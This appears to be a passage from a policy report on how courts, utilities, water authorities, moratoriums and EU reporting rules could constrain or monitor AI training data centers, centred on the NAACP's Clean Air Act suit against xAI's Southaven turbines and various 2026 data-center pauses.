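On 15 June the federal government asked to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (Department of Justice, 2026) argues that the Clean Air Act gives the main responsibility for enforcement to EPA and the states, and lets the federal government intervene in any citizen suit "as a matter of right". It reasons that a right to become a party must include a party's right to drop the case. The motion also argues that because civil penalties in a citizen suit go to the US Treasury, a private group that seeks them is using the government's power to enforce the law, which the Constitution gives to the president.

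The lawyers also explained why the government wanted the case to end, attaching a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer of the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department. He described Grok, xAI's AI model, as one of only three frontier models suitable for critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. He said it had helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours in Operation Epic Fury. He warned of severe effects if a lack of power kept the military's version of Grok from being "deployed, refined, and upgraded". Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, added a letter saying that a shutdown would damage the state's economy.

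The Justice Department argued that a court could not review its decision to drop an enforcement case, whatever the reasons. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) quotes Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, objecting that the department was claiming it could dismiss a suit "on any ground and all grounds". In July the department added EPA's administrator to its motion, correcting an apparent mistake in the original filing, according to *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026).

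On 19 October, Judge Brown accepted that the government could join the case but held that it could not end it, according to Moltzen (2026) in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. She reasoned that Congress meant citizens to be able to sue when regulators decline to, and that the government can block them only by bringing and diligently pursuing its own case. She called the national-security argument irrelevant to the motion.

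The text of the statute favors her reading. The False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government, expressly allows the government to dismiss their cases, and the Clean Air Act has no such clause. The government's best argument is that it doesn't need one because the Constitution already gives it the power to dismiss. xAI went further in its own motion and argued that all citizen suits are unconstitutional. Other companies have made this argument, including in two cases that the Supreme Court declined to hear in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

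Judge Brown rejected xAI's version of this argument on 30 October, along with the mobile-source defense. She wrote that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name and "seek penalties that redress harm to themselves", even though the money goes to the Treasury. According to The Vanguard USA, she also held that the NAACP was entitled to sue under the Act.

The two rulings don't settle the facts, because on a motion to dismiss a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Judge Brown has decided that the mobile-source exemption doesn't cover these turbines, but not how much they emit, whether xAI broke the law, or what it should do if it did.

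#### The crossclaim and the appeals

On 23 October, four days after losing its motion, the government made the same argument in a crossclaim (a claim by one party against another within the same lawsuit) against the NAACP. The government asks Judge Brown to declare that the case "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". It had already tried to appeal in the summer, after she said in a conference call that she intended to deny its motion. She ruled that this appeal was premature, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, refused to pause the case for it.

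*Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that the government asked Judge Brown on 30 November for permission to appeal her refusal to dismiss the suit. A party in federal court normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing, but a trial judge can allow an earlier appeal on a legal question that might decide the case. In *Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects appeals on whether a citizen suit can continue when the federal government objects and whether turbines on trailers need permits.

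The first question matters more for data centers in general. Nearly every major federal environmental statute allows citizen suits, including those on water pollution and hazardous waste, so a win for the government could let it end private cases under all of them. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* points out that a win for the NAACP would confirm that companies can face private enforcement even after a state agency has signed off. The Fifth Circuit may be more sympathetic to the government than Judge Brown was. The Justice Department's motion quotes a nonbinding 2024 dissent in which a Fifth Circuit judge wrote that citizen suits need the consent of the governing authorities.

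### Could the case stop Colossus 2?

The NAACP asks for civil penalties of up to $124,426 per day for each violation. If Judge Brown counted each of the three claims as one continuous violation since the first turbines arrived on 1 August 2025, the maximum would have reached about $170 million by the end of October 2026. That is less than 1% of the $20 billion that the Associated Press reports for the data center. If she counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum for even one claim would exceed $1 billion. But judges rarely impose the maximum, and under the statute they must consider a company's good faith, so the state's letter could reduce the penalty even though it did not exempt the turbines.

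A company racing to train a model can treat a penalty that comes years later as a business expense, so an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is the greater threat. The NAACP wants xAI to stop the turbines "unless and until" it has permits, and on 6 May it asked for a preliminary injunction, the kind of temporary order that stopped work at Pine Island. Judge Brown scheduled a hearing of evidence for 24 August, but she had not ruled on the request when she issued her October decisions. Almost seven months passed between the request and the government's latest attempt to appeal, enough time for two 90-day training runs, one after the other.

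The judge doesn't have to grant the injunction even if xAI is breaking the law. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the US Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico during weapons training without the water-pollution permit it needed. The Supreme Court held that a judge could order the Navy to apply for the permit and let the training continue in the meantime. Before granting a preliminary injunction, courts also weigh the harm to each side and the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court gave great weight to the Navy's need to train with sonar.

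National security may therefore matter at this stage because it is relevant to whether stopping the turbines would serve the public, although it was irrelevant to whether the government could dismiss the lawsuit. The military's use of Grok might persuade the judge to give xAI a deadline to install pollution controls, or to shut down only some of the turbines. The NAACP's strongest reply is that its members breathe the emissions in the meantime. The group says that air monitors in the county already show ozone above the federal standard, and that the best available controls could cut nitrogen oxides from the dirtiest turbines by 90% or more.

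An order would still leave xAI free to train at its first Memphis site, on rented computers or with whatever grid power Colossus 2 has. xAI also has a permanent replacement for the turbines on the way. Mississippi has issued MZX Tech a permit for 41 turbines of other makes on the same property, with a capacity of 1,200 MW and a limit of 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Tom's Hardware reports that the company said in August it would replace the unpermitted units with a larger permitted plant, which could take a year or more. The new plant would have more than twice the capacity of the original 27 turbines and about a quarter of their potential nitrogen oxide emissions. This would greatly benefit residents and give Colossus 2 more electricity for training.

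A group worried mainly about AI could bring a similar case if its members lived close enough to a site to be harmed by its pollution. Courts can examine a government's true motive for a decision, but a citizen plaintiff's motive generally doesn't matter once the plaintiff has shown an injury and a violation. The group would have to prove an emissions violation, and it would lose its case as soon as the operator cleaned up and got a permit.

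### Grid connections and emergency cuts

A company that wants to avoid burning gas has to get its power from someone else. In most of the United States, the local utility connects a new data center on terms that a state commission has approved. Utilities generally have to serve customers in their area, so they can seldom refuse outright, but they can make a large customer wait until there is enough capacity and charge it for new lines. Once the site is connected, the utility can cut it off if it doesn't pay, if it endangers the network or if there is a power shortage.

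Companies install turbines partly to avoid waiting for grid power. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that generates most of Tennessee's electricity, must approve any new load above 100 MW. It approved 150 MW for xAI's first Memphis site in November 2024. The NAACP alleges that by August of that year xAI already had 16 turbines there, with a combined capacity of about 105 MW and no air permits. Generating power on site let xAI avoid the wait for grid power but made it subject to air rules.

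State commissions also decide whether utilities may build the power plants that a data center needs. Entergy Louisiana is already building three gas plants for Meta's $50 billion Hyperion data center and wants to build seven more. The state's Public Service Commission is due to vote on the seven on 16 December 2026. WWNO's *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026) reports that three local groups have asked a judge to block the vote. Entergy applied under the commission's "Lightning Directive", which lets utilities skip a rule meant to make them seek the cheapest option for customers. The groups say the commission adopted the directive without telling the public what it was changing. They cite a 1977 ruling by the state's Supreme Court that a change in procedure made without notice is "invalid and of no effect". The commission replies that the directive "was not a rule change".

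When a commission refuses such a plant, it is usually because of the cost to other customers. Refusal would limit Hyperion's growth but would not affect the three plants under construction.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity transmission between states and has historically let the states regulate how customers connect to the grid. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed it to consider a rule for connecting loads above 20 MW directly to the interstate grid, and asked it to act by the end of April 2026. Under his proposal, large users would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they required, and those that agreed to cut their consumption on request would be connected faster. In December 2025 FERC also ordered PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, to write rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant, including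 services for customers willing to accept interruptions. Both measures are meant to connect large users quickly without overloading the grid. The interruptions they allow depend on grid conditions, so a regulator could not use them to single out a training run.

Texas has the most direct power to switch a large user off. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers customers of 75 MW or more, so it would cover the 100 MW example site. Customers connected after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply remotely when it must impose blackouts. In an emergency, the operator can also tell data centers with enough backup generation to switch to that generation or reduce demand. Critical industrial customers and gas facilities are exempt. The state can use this power only while the grid is short of electricity.

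Such a cut would hardly affect a training run. A full day without power would delay the 90-day example run by about 1%, plus the time needed to redo any work since the last saved copy. Backup generators or batteries could cover much of the outage, although air permits limit how many hours generators may run. The rule would not apply to a site with its own gas plant and no grid connection.

European grid operators have gone further in refusing new connections. Ireland's data centers used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator EirGrid accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. Under terms the Irish energy regulator set out in December 2025, new sites must provide their own generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match their demand and supply the wider market. After a transition period, they must also cover 80% of their annual consumption with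 new renewable electricity produced in Ireland. A large data center in Ireland now needs a grid connection and an emissions licence for its generators, each from a different authority.

The Dutch grid is so congested that thousands of businesses are waiting for a new or larger connection. The regulator lets grid operators prioritize users that ease the congestion or provide services such as security and health care, which ordinary data centers do not do. Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, temporarily stopped signing new connection agreements in 2026 because it had requests for far more power than the country uses at its peak.

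These limits can keep a cluster from being built or expanded, but a site that already has its connection generally keeps it. A developer that wanted to train larger models would face the limits at its next expansion.

### Water permits

Cutting off cooling water could in principle stop a cluster quickly. If an evaporative cooling system runs dry, the servers overheat within minutes and the operator has to shut them down. Whether a public authority can cut off the water depends on where it comes from.

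A company that pumps from a river or an aquifer usually needs permission from the state or national water authority. In Minnesota it needs a permit to take more than 10,000 gallons (about 38,000 litres) a day. The state's Department of Natural Resources can refuse a permit if the source can't support the use, and it suspends permits to take water from rivers that run too low. In much of the western United States older water rights take priority, so a new data center would be among the first to lose its supply in a drought. England requires a licence to take more than 20,000 litres a day, and from 2028 the Environment Agency will be able to change or revoke many older licences without compensation where they damage the environment. EU countries must generally require prior authorization for taking water and review those authorizations periodically.

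The example site, running at full power with evaporative cooling, would use roughly 2.7 to 4.3 million litres a day, far above either threshold. It could avoid applying for a permit by buying water from a city or a water company, which already has one. That supplier can refuse if it doesn't have enough water, or restrict use in a drought. In England a water company may turn down new business customers if supplying them would put its existing obligations at risk.

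The Imperial Irrigation District in southern California has unusual leverage over the data center that Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing wants to build, because it supplies both water and electricity to the valley. The district has a right to about 3.8 trillion litres of Colorado River water a year, most of which goes to farms. That is nearly 4,000 times what the data center would use, so the district would struggle to justify refusing to supply the project because of a regional water shortage, though local pipes or treatment plants might still be too small. Electricity is the better ground for limiting the project, because the data center would need 330 MW and the whole district needs little more than 1,000 MW at its peak.

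Operators also need permission to discharge cooling water. Evaporation concentrates salts and treatment chemicals in the water that remains, so operators have to drain some of it regularly. Under the US Clean Water Act, discharging it into a river or lake requires a permit that lasts up to five years. EPA or the state can limit the water's temperature and contents and can revoke the permit for violations. Discharging without a permit is a continuing violation, and private groups can sue over it, as the NAACP did over air pollution. Many operators avoid this permit by sending the water to a city sewer, where they need the utility's consent and have to meet its limits.

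An operator can most reliably avoid both kinds of water permit by using very little water, as Google proposed to do in Santiago when it switched to air cooling. Air cooling needs more electricity, especially in hot weather, so the operator has to ask for a larger grid connection or run more turbines. More turbines make it harder to stay below the emissions limits that define a major source of air pollution.

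## Can a government pause data-center building, and would that slow training?

A permitting agency reviews one site at a time, and a company that meets the conditions will usually get its permit. A moratorium lets a government stop a whole class of projects without finding fault with any of them. Several American governments imposed moratoriums on data centers in 2026. Courts generally allow a moratorium if the government has the legal power to impose it, uses the time to prepare permanent rules and doesn't take too long. The effect on AI training has probably been small so far, because these pauses apply to new construction and leave existing data centers running.

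New York justified its pause by citing the environmental footprint of data centers. A bill in the US Senate would pause data-center construction nationwide because of the dangers of AI itself.

### New York's Executive Order 62

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers on 14 July 2026. Under Executive Order No. 62, the Department of Environmental Conservation, which issues the state's air, water and wetland permits, must set aside applications to build or expand any data center that can use 50 MW or more. Applications that the department had declared complete by that date can go ahead. The order may exempt them because New York law sets deadlines for the department to decide complete applications.

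The order doesn't cover local permits (Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026), so a developer can keep collecting zoning approvals during the pause. But it will rarely be able to finish the project without state approval, because a site of this size normally needs a state air permit for its backup generators.

The order exempts sites that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), it also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that the state set up with its universities to do AI research. A frontier developer might argue that a training cluster is a research facility because so much of its computing goes to experiments, but it would probably struggle to make that case because the order's examples are academic. Still, the exemption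 for Empire AI shows that the state is not trying to stop people from training AI models.

While the pause lasts, the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, must prepare a generic environmental impact statement, a single study of a whole category of projects. The study must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The pause ends when the department submits the final study and its findings. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no fixed deadline.

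Hochul had opposed a "flat-out moratorium" as late as May. She told ABC News that the scale of the 30 pending applications helped change her mind, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). She then made the pause a centerpiece of her reelection campaign. In August, a Siena University poll found that voters supported it two to one.

The state legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June. It would pause permits for data centers above 20 MW for one year and set permanent requirements for renewable energy, labor standards and payments to host communities. Unlike the governor's order, it would exempt projects already under construction. As of 23 November, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she has until the end of the year. Tech:NYC,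 a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to the bill. Companies would presumably have fought the order harder if they had expected it to set back their models.

### The Senate bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

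The findings in S. 4214, which set out why Congress is acting, consist almost entirely of statements by technology executives and AI researchers. Many are about jobs, such as Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman's prediction that AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. Only one of the 16 entries describes a data center's footprint, that of Meta's site in Louisiana, which is to use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. Several others are calls to slow down, including a March 2023 open letter that asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, whereas the bill would pause data-center building.

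The bill covers any site that a company uses to develop or operate AI models "at scale", however little power it draws, and leaves "at scale" undefined. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or bring liquid coolant to the chips. A rack of Nvidia's recent AI servers draws well over 100 kilowatts, so practically every modern training cluster above the 20-megawatt threshold would qualify. A large weather-forecasting supercomputer that never ran an AI model would qualify too. This physical test is broad, but an inspector can apply it by looking at cables and pipes, and a developer can't escape it by denying that its work is AI at scale.

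Once the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading such a site, but existing sites could keep operating. The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. If upgrading includes replacing old chips with new ones, the bill would limit existing clusters as well as future ones, and would affect training much more than any pause in force today.

The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. These laws would have to:

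- make the federal government review AI products before their release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and don't threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";

- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the wealth of AI companies with the public;

- ensure that later data centers don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies, that they create union jobs, and that affected communities can reject them.

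A later Congress could ignore the list and repeal the moratorium, so the conditions would have only political force. Also, under these conditions the government would review a model only before release, so a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it inside the company.

The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, with power to issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. The reports would cover energy, water, emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, jobs and finances. They would not cover computation, training runs or models, so a law that Congress passed out of fear of AI would give the government almost no information about the AI itself.

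### Texas and the local pauses

Texas paused far more building than New York did. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the state's main grid, and barred projects from moving forward until it was finished. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) reports that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, had requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. About 90% of the new requests were for data centers.

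On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, again with no fixed end date, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). In October two campaign groups noticed that the state was still clearing some construction permits for data centers. The environmental agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper.

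The agency resumed normal permit reviews in mid-November, after less than eight weeks. By then Abbott had lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned on keeping approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that ERCOT planned to present its full audit on 10 December. Hinojosa takes office in January, so Texas could pause again within weeks.

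Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. In the summer, WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026) counted ten bills similar to S. 4214 in six states. By late October, the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted at least 15 states besides New York that were considering a ban or a pause.

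Local governments have moved faster. Seattle has paused new data centers while it studies their impact, and communities in Minnesota and Michigan have also adopted pauses. In June the town board of East Fishkill, north of New York City, passed a three-year moratorium after a possible 1,000 MW project appeared in the state's grid queue. According to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026), the project could be the largest data center in New York.

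### What makes a moratorium lawful

A government can pause data-center building only if it has the legal power to do so. Hill County, south of Dallas, approved a one-year moratorium in May 2026 over concerns about water supply and quality of life. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) reports that the vote followed hours of negative testimony from residents. But Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, generally have no zoning power. A developer, RCM Hill, sued in federal court for $100 million, and two weeks after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind it and replaced it with a development checklist. RCM Hill dropped its case in return for $100,000 in legal fees, so no court ruled on the county's powers.

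The government also needs a reason for a pause, usually a study that will lead to permanent rules. Minnesota lets a city impose an interim ordinance for up to a year while it studies its planning rules. California has a stricter test for emergency ordinances, requiring officials to find a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The developer of the Imperial County complex argued that local opposition alone could not meet this test. At a hearing in July, the judge pressed the county to say what "irreparable harm" justified its moratorium. The county repealed the moratorium in October under a court order, but the project still had to go through environmental review.

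Developers can also claim vested rights, which let a project continue under the old rules if it was far enough along when the rules changed. ECO TIP West, which plans a 750 MW data center in Chatham County, North Carolina, says it spent more than $11 million relying on a county permit confirming that zoning allowed the project. The county then adopted a moratorium, and the company sued. North Carolina law generally exempts developers from a moratorium if they have spent substantial amounts in good faith based on a valid approval, unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety. If the permit was valid, the company's case therefore looks stronger than a general complaint about the pause. The case was still in court when WilmerHale surveyed these disputes in the summer.

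The last constraint is that the government may have to compensate landowners. The US Constitution requires it to pay when it takes private property, and in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) the Supreme Court applied this to rules that temporarily deprive an owner of all use of land. But in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a moratorium is not automatically a taking. Landowners around Lake Tahoe had been unable to build for 32 months while the agency wrote a plan. Judges must weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. The Court added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

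New York's order looks fairly safe by these standards. The governor is directing a department under her control, the study is genuine, and landowners can still use their land for something else. The order's weakest point is that it has no end date, which will matter more if the study runs far beyond a year. East Fishkill's three-year pause is already longer than the one at Lake Tahoe.

S. 4214 would have firmer legal authority because Congress can regulate interstate commerce, but it would stop half-finished campuses indefinitely and without a study. Owners could demand very large sums in compensation. A successful claim normally gets the owner money and leaves the law in place, so the issue is more how much Congress would be willing to pay than whether it could order the halt.

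### Could Washington override the states?

Federal action has mostly not addressed pauses on data center building. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. The order said the draft should not override state laws on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms.

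The Senate has since passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33. It would make data centers above 20 MW pay more of the grid costs they cause, shorten environmental assessments and limit the cancellation of permits. The bill still needs approval from the House of Representatives, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026). None of the provisions TechRadar describes would lift a state or local pause.

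Developers can still argue in court that existing federal law overrides a pause. WilmerHale expects claims under the Federal Power Act, which governs interstate electricity, and under the Constitution's limits on state laws that burden interstate commerce. It also lists free-speech claims under the First Amendment. Such a claim would be far-fetched against New York's order, which concerns power and water, but more plausible against a law like S. 4214, which singles out buildings because of the AI models developed in them.

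### Would a pause slow training?

The pauses in force do not affect clusters that are already running. A developer can start a training run the day after a moratorium begins in a data center the state approved years earlier. Most runs in 2027 will take place in such data centers.

Developers can also move capacity from inference to training. Suppose a developer divides its computing equally among training, experiments and inference, uses its whole training share for one run, and loses access to all new capacity during a pause. By moving half of its inference capacity to the run, it could make the run 1.5 times as large. At the growth rate EPRI forecast, this would keep the developer on trend for another five or six months. Moving all of its inference and experiment capacity to the run would keep it on trend for 12 to 17 months.

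No company would go that far, because inference brings in the revenue and experiments produce the next model. A pause would therefore probably lead first to higher prices, slower service or fewer experiments, and only later to smaller training runs. Fewer experiments could also slow progress, but outsiders would have trouble seeing the slowdown.

Companies can also build elsewhere, and New York is an easy state to leave. Its grid queue held nearly 12 gigawatts of large requests in May 2026, about a fortieth of the Texas figure. Many requests in such queues are speculative, and a company with projects in several states can shift its money to another state.

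Companies got around the August pause without leaving Texas because it applied to grid connections. Texas Standard's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a pause on data center approvals* notes that many data centers don't need ERCOT's approval. These include campuses that burn gas on site and never join the grid, and any site around El Paso, which is on a different grid and where Meta is building a data center designed to reach 1,000 MW. Companies that supply on-site generation expected the uncertainty to bring them business, according to New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls*. Abbott's September order made it harder to use on-site gas for a while, since gas plants need air permits.

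The best evidence of how that affected AI developers comes from Cleanview, a company that sells data on power projects and checks the state's permit records daily. Its newsletter article *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the state approved 2.9 gigawatts of on-site gas plants for data centers within days of resuming approvals. That brought the total with permits to 24 gigawatts, of which only about 3 were operating or under construction. One of the new permits lets SpaceX, which now owns xAI, install 35 mobile turbines near Brownsville. Cleanview's satellite images indicate that SpaceX had begun installing them before it had the permit.

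Two other campuses were more exposed. The one Vantage is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County has a permit for 709 MW of gas engines, less than half of what it needs. Anthropic's campus south of Dallas has a permit for about 490 MW of a planned 1,600. Construction continued at both during the pause. Thomas thinks OpenAI's remaining permit will probably come through before Abbott leaves office, but he sees much more risk for Anthropic. Anthropic's permitted engines could support a frontier run in early 2027 only if the run's power needs were at the low end of what EPRI's forecast implies. If Hinojosa withholds permits for the remaining engines for a year or more, a state pause could start to limit what a frontier developer can train at a particular site, and Anthropic would have to find the power elsewhere.

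The permanent rules that follow a pause may matter more than the delay. Hochul has suggested that developers pay $1 million per megawatt to the communities where they build. That would be $100 million for the 100 MW example site. A large AI company could afford this, but it would make a site in another state more attractive.

### Singapore's pause

The longest completed pause was in Singapore, where the government in effect stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Data centers used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. The government lifted the pause in 2022 and invited companies to compete for a limited amount of capacity under strict efficiency standards. In 2023 it chose four proposals totaling about 80 MW, less than the 100 MW example site would use.

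Operators built across the border instead. Johor, the Malaysian state opposite Singapore, had about 10 MW of data center capacity in 2021. Within about three years it had well over 1,000 MW, counting sites under construction or planned. Batam, an Indonesian island a short ferry ride from Singapore, also attracted data centers.

The pause was probably not the only cause of this growth. Much of the growth came after 2022, when demand for AI computing surged around the world, and Johor also had cheaper land and power. Some of its customers were Chinese companies, which had their own reason to rent computers abroad because the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. But large data centers take a year or two to build, and Singapore kept new capacity scarce after the pause, so the pause very likely pushed some projects over the border. The figures can't separate those projects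 from the ones that would have gone to Johor anyway.

Singapore's pause is even weaker evidence about training. It ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Singapore's data centers mainly served cloud customers, banks and internet users in the region, who want servers nearby so that responses arrive quickly. A training run doesn't need to be near users and can go wherever there is power, so it should be easier to move. Large size makes moving harder, though, because few places could soon supply 1,000 MW to a developer whose campus a government blocked. Johor needed several years and many operators to reach that scale.

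### A national halt

Local pauses are weak because developers can build elsewhere. S. 4214 would stop them from moving to another state, and it would require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so building abroad would become much harder, although China would still have its own chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States held about three quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers, so a national pause would cover most of the industry's present sites.

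If such a halt began in early 2027, the largest finished sites would have about 1,000 MW each. On EPRI's trend, a frontier run would need that much two months to a year later. Developers could then spread a run over several sites or take capacity from inference, which might postpone the limit by another year. After that, the power available to a single run would stop growing. Models could still improve, since developers keep finding ways to train with less computation, as DeepSeek did.

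## What do EU reporting duties reveal about AI training?

To act on a training run, a regulator first has to know that it is happening. The EU collects two sets of energy figures that might help. Data center operators report how much electricity and water each site uses in a year, without breaking it down by model, and AI developers must document how much energy each model consumed.

### What operators report

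Article 12 of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, adopted in 2023, requires member states to make data centers disclose their energy performance every year if their computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Data centers that exclusively serve defence or civil protection are exempt. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The first reports were due in September 2024. Since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May, and each report covers the previous calendar year.

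The duty falls on whoever operates the data center, so a developer that rents computers there doesn't report anything. The operator gives the site's name, owner and municipality, along with 24 indicators. These include installed computing power, total energy use, the energy used by the computers alone, water, reused heat, renewable energy and data traffic. Most are annual totals or averages, and none shows consumption by hour, customer or type of work. The reports go into a European database, where the Commission can see all of them and each member state can see those from its own territory.

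The regulation uses the reports to calculate four indicators:

- Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total energy over computing energy. If the 100 MW example site uses 876 GWh in a year and its computers account for 730 GWh of that, its PUE is 876 ÷ 730 = 1.2.

- Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water the site takes in, in litres, for each kilowatt-hour its computers use.

- The energy reuse factor is the share of the site's energy that it passes on as useful heat, for instance to a district heating network.

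- The renewable energy factor is the share of the site's energy that comes from renewable sources, including power covered by certificates the operator has bought.

All four indicators are ratios, so they don't depend on size. If a developer doubled its training at a site and the cooling system stayed equally efficient, the indicators would hardly change.

Many operators appear not to report at all. For 2025, operators reported a total of 20.7 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity and over 8 million cubic metres of water, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană este acuzată că ascunde consumul uriaș de energie și apă*, which relays a Politico story. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) cites an IEA estimate that EU data centers used 68 TWh in 2024. The reported electricity use is less than a third of that estimate, though some of the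 gap comes from sites too small to have to report.

IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026) estimates that roughly 770 facilities must report. That figure probably counts only the sites that do report, because the Netherlands alone has 186 above the reporting threshold. Reported electricity use rose 26% between 2024 and 2025, but part of the increase may come from operators reporting for the first time.

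### The proposed energy label

On 21 September 2026 the Commission presented a scheme that would turn these figures into a public label like the ones on refrigerators. Each site would get a grade from A to G for energy and another for water. The European Commission's March draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), sets the classes as follows.

| Class | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
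|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 0.1 |
| B | over 1.15, up to 1.25 | over 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | over 1.25, up to 1.35 | over 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| D | over 1.35, up to 1.5 | over 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | over 1.5, up to 1.7 | over 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | over 1.7, up to 1.9 | over 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | over 1.9 | over 1.0 |

The top and bottom thresholds are the same in the September version, according to The National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). With a PUE of 1.2, the example site would get a B for energy. If its evaporative cooling used 1.1 litres of water per kilowatt-hour or more, it would get a G for water. Switching to dry cooling would probably raise the water grade to an A but might lower the energy grade.

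The label would also show the site's operator, location, electricity sources and size category. The top category is everything above 10 MW, so it would include both the example site and a 1,000 MW campus. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) notes that the scheme doesn't publish a site's total electricity use and sets no limit on energy or water use.

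The scheme was not yet law in November. The Commission had approved the text, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to object. They can reject it but not amend it. Both were still examining it when a parliamentary committee discussed it on 10 November, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*. If neither objects or asks for more time, the regulation takes effect 20 days after publication, in about mid-December at the earliest. The database would issue the first labels by 15 August 2027.

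### Limits on efficiency and faster permits

No EU rule limits how much energy a data center may use. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires sites above 1 MW to use their waste heat, unless they can show that this isn't technically or economically feasible. The Commission is consulting until 14 December 2026 on minimum performance standards. According to IO+, the thresholds under discussion include a PUE below 1.5 for existing sites by 2030 and below 1.3 in the design of new ones. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), from an EU agency, gives the second quarter of 2027 as the planned date for a legislative proposal. Parliament and the Council would still have to pass it, so IO+ is too early in expecting the standards to become binding that quarter.

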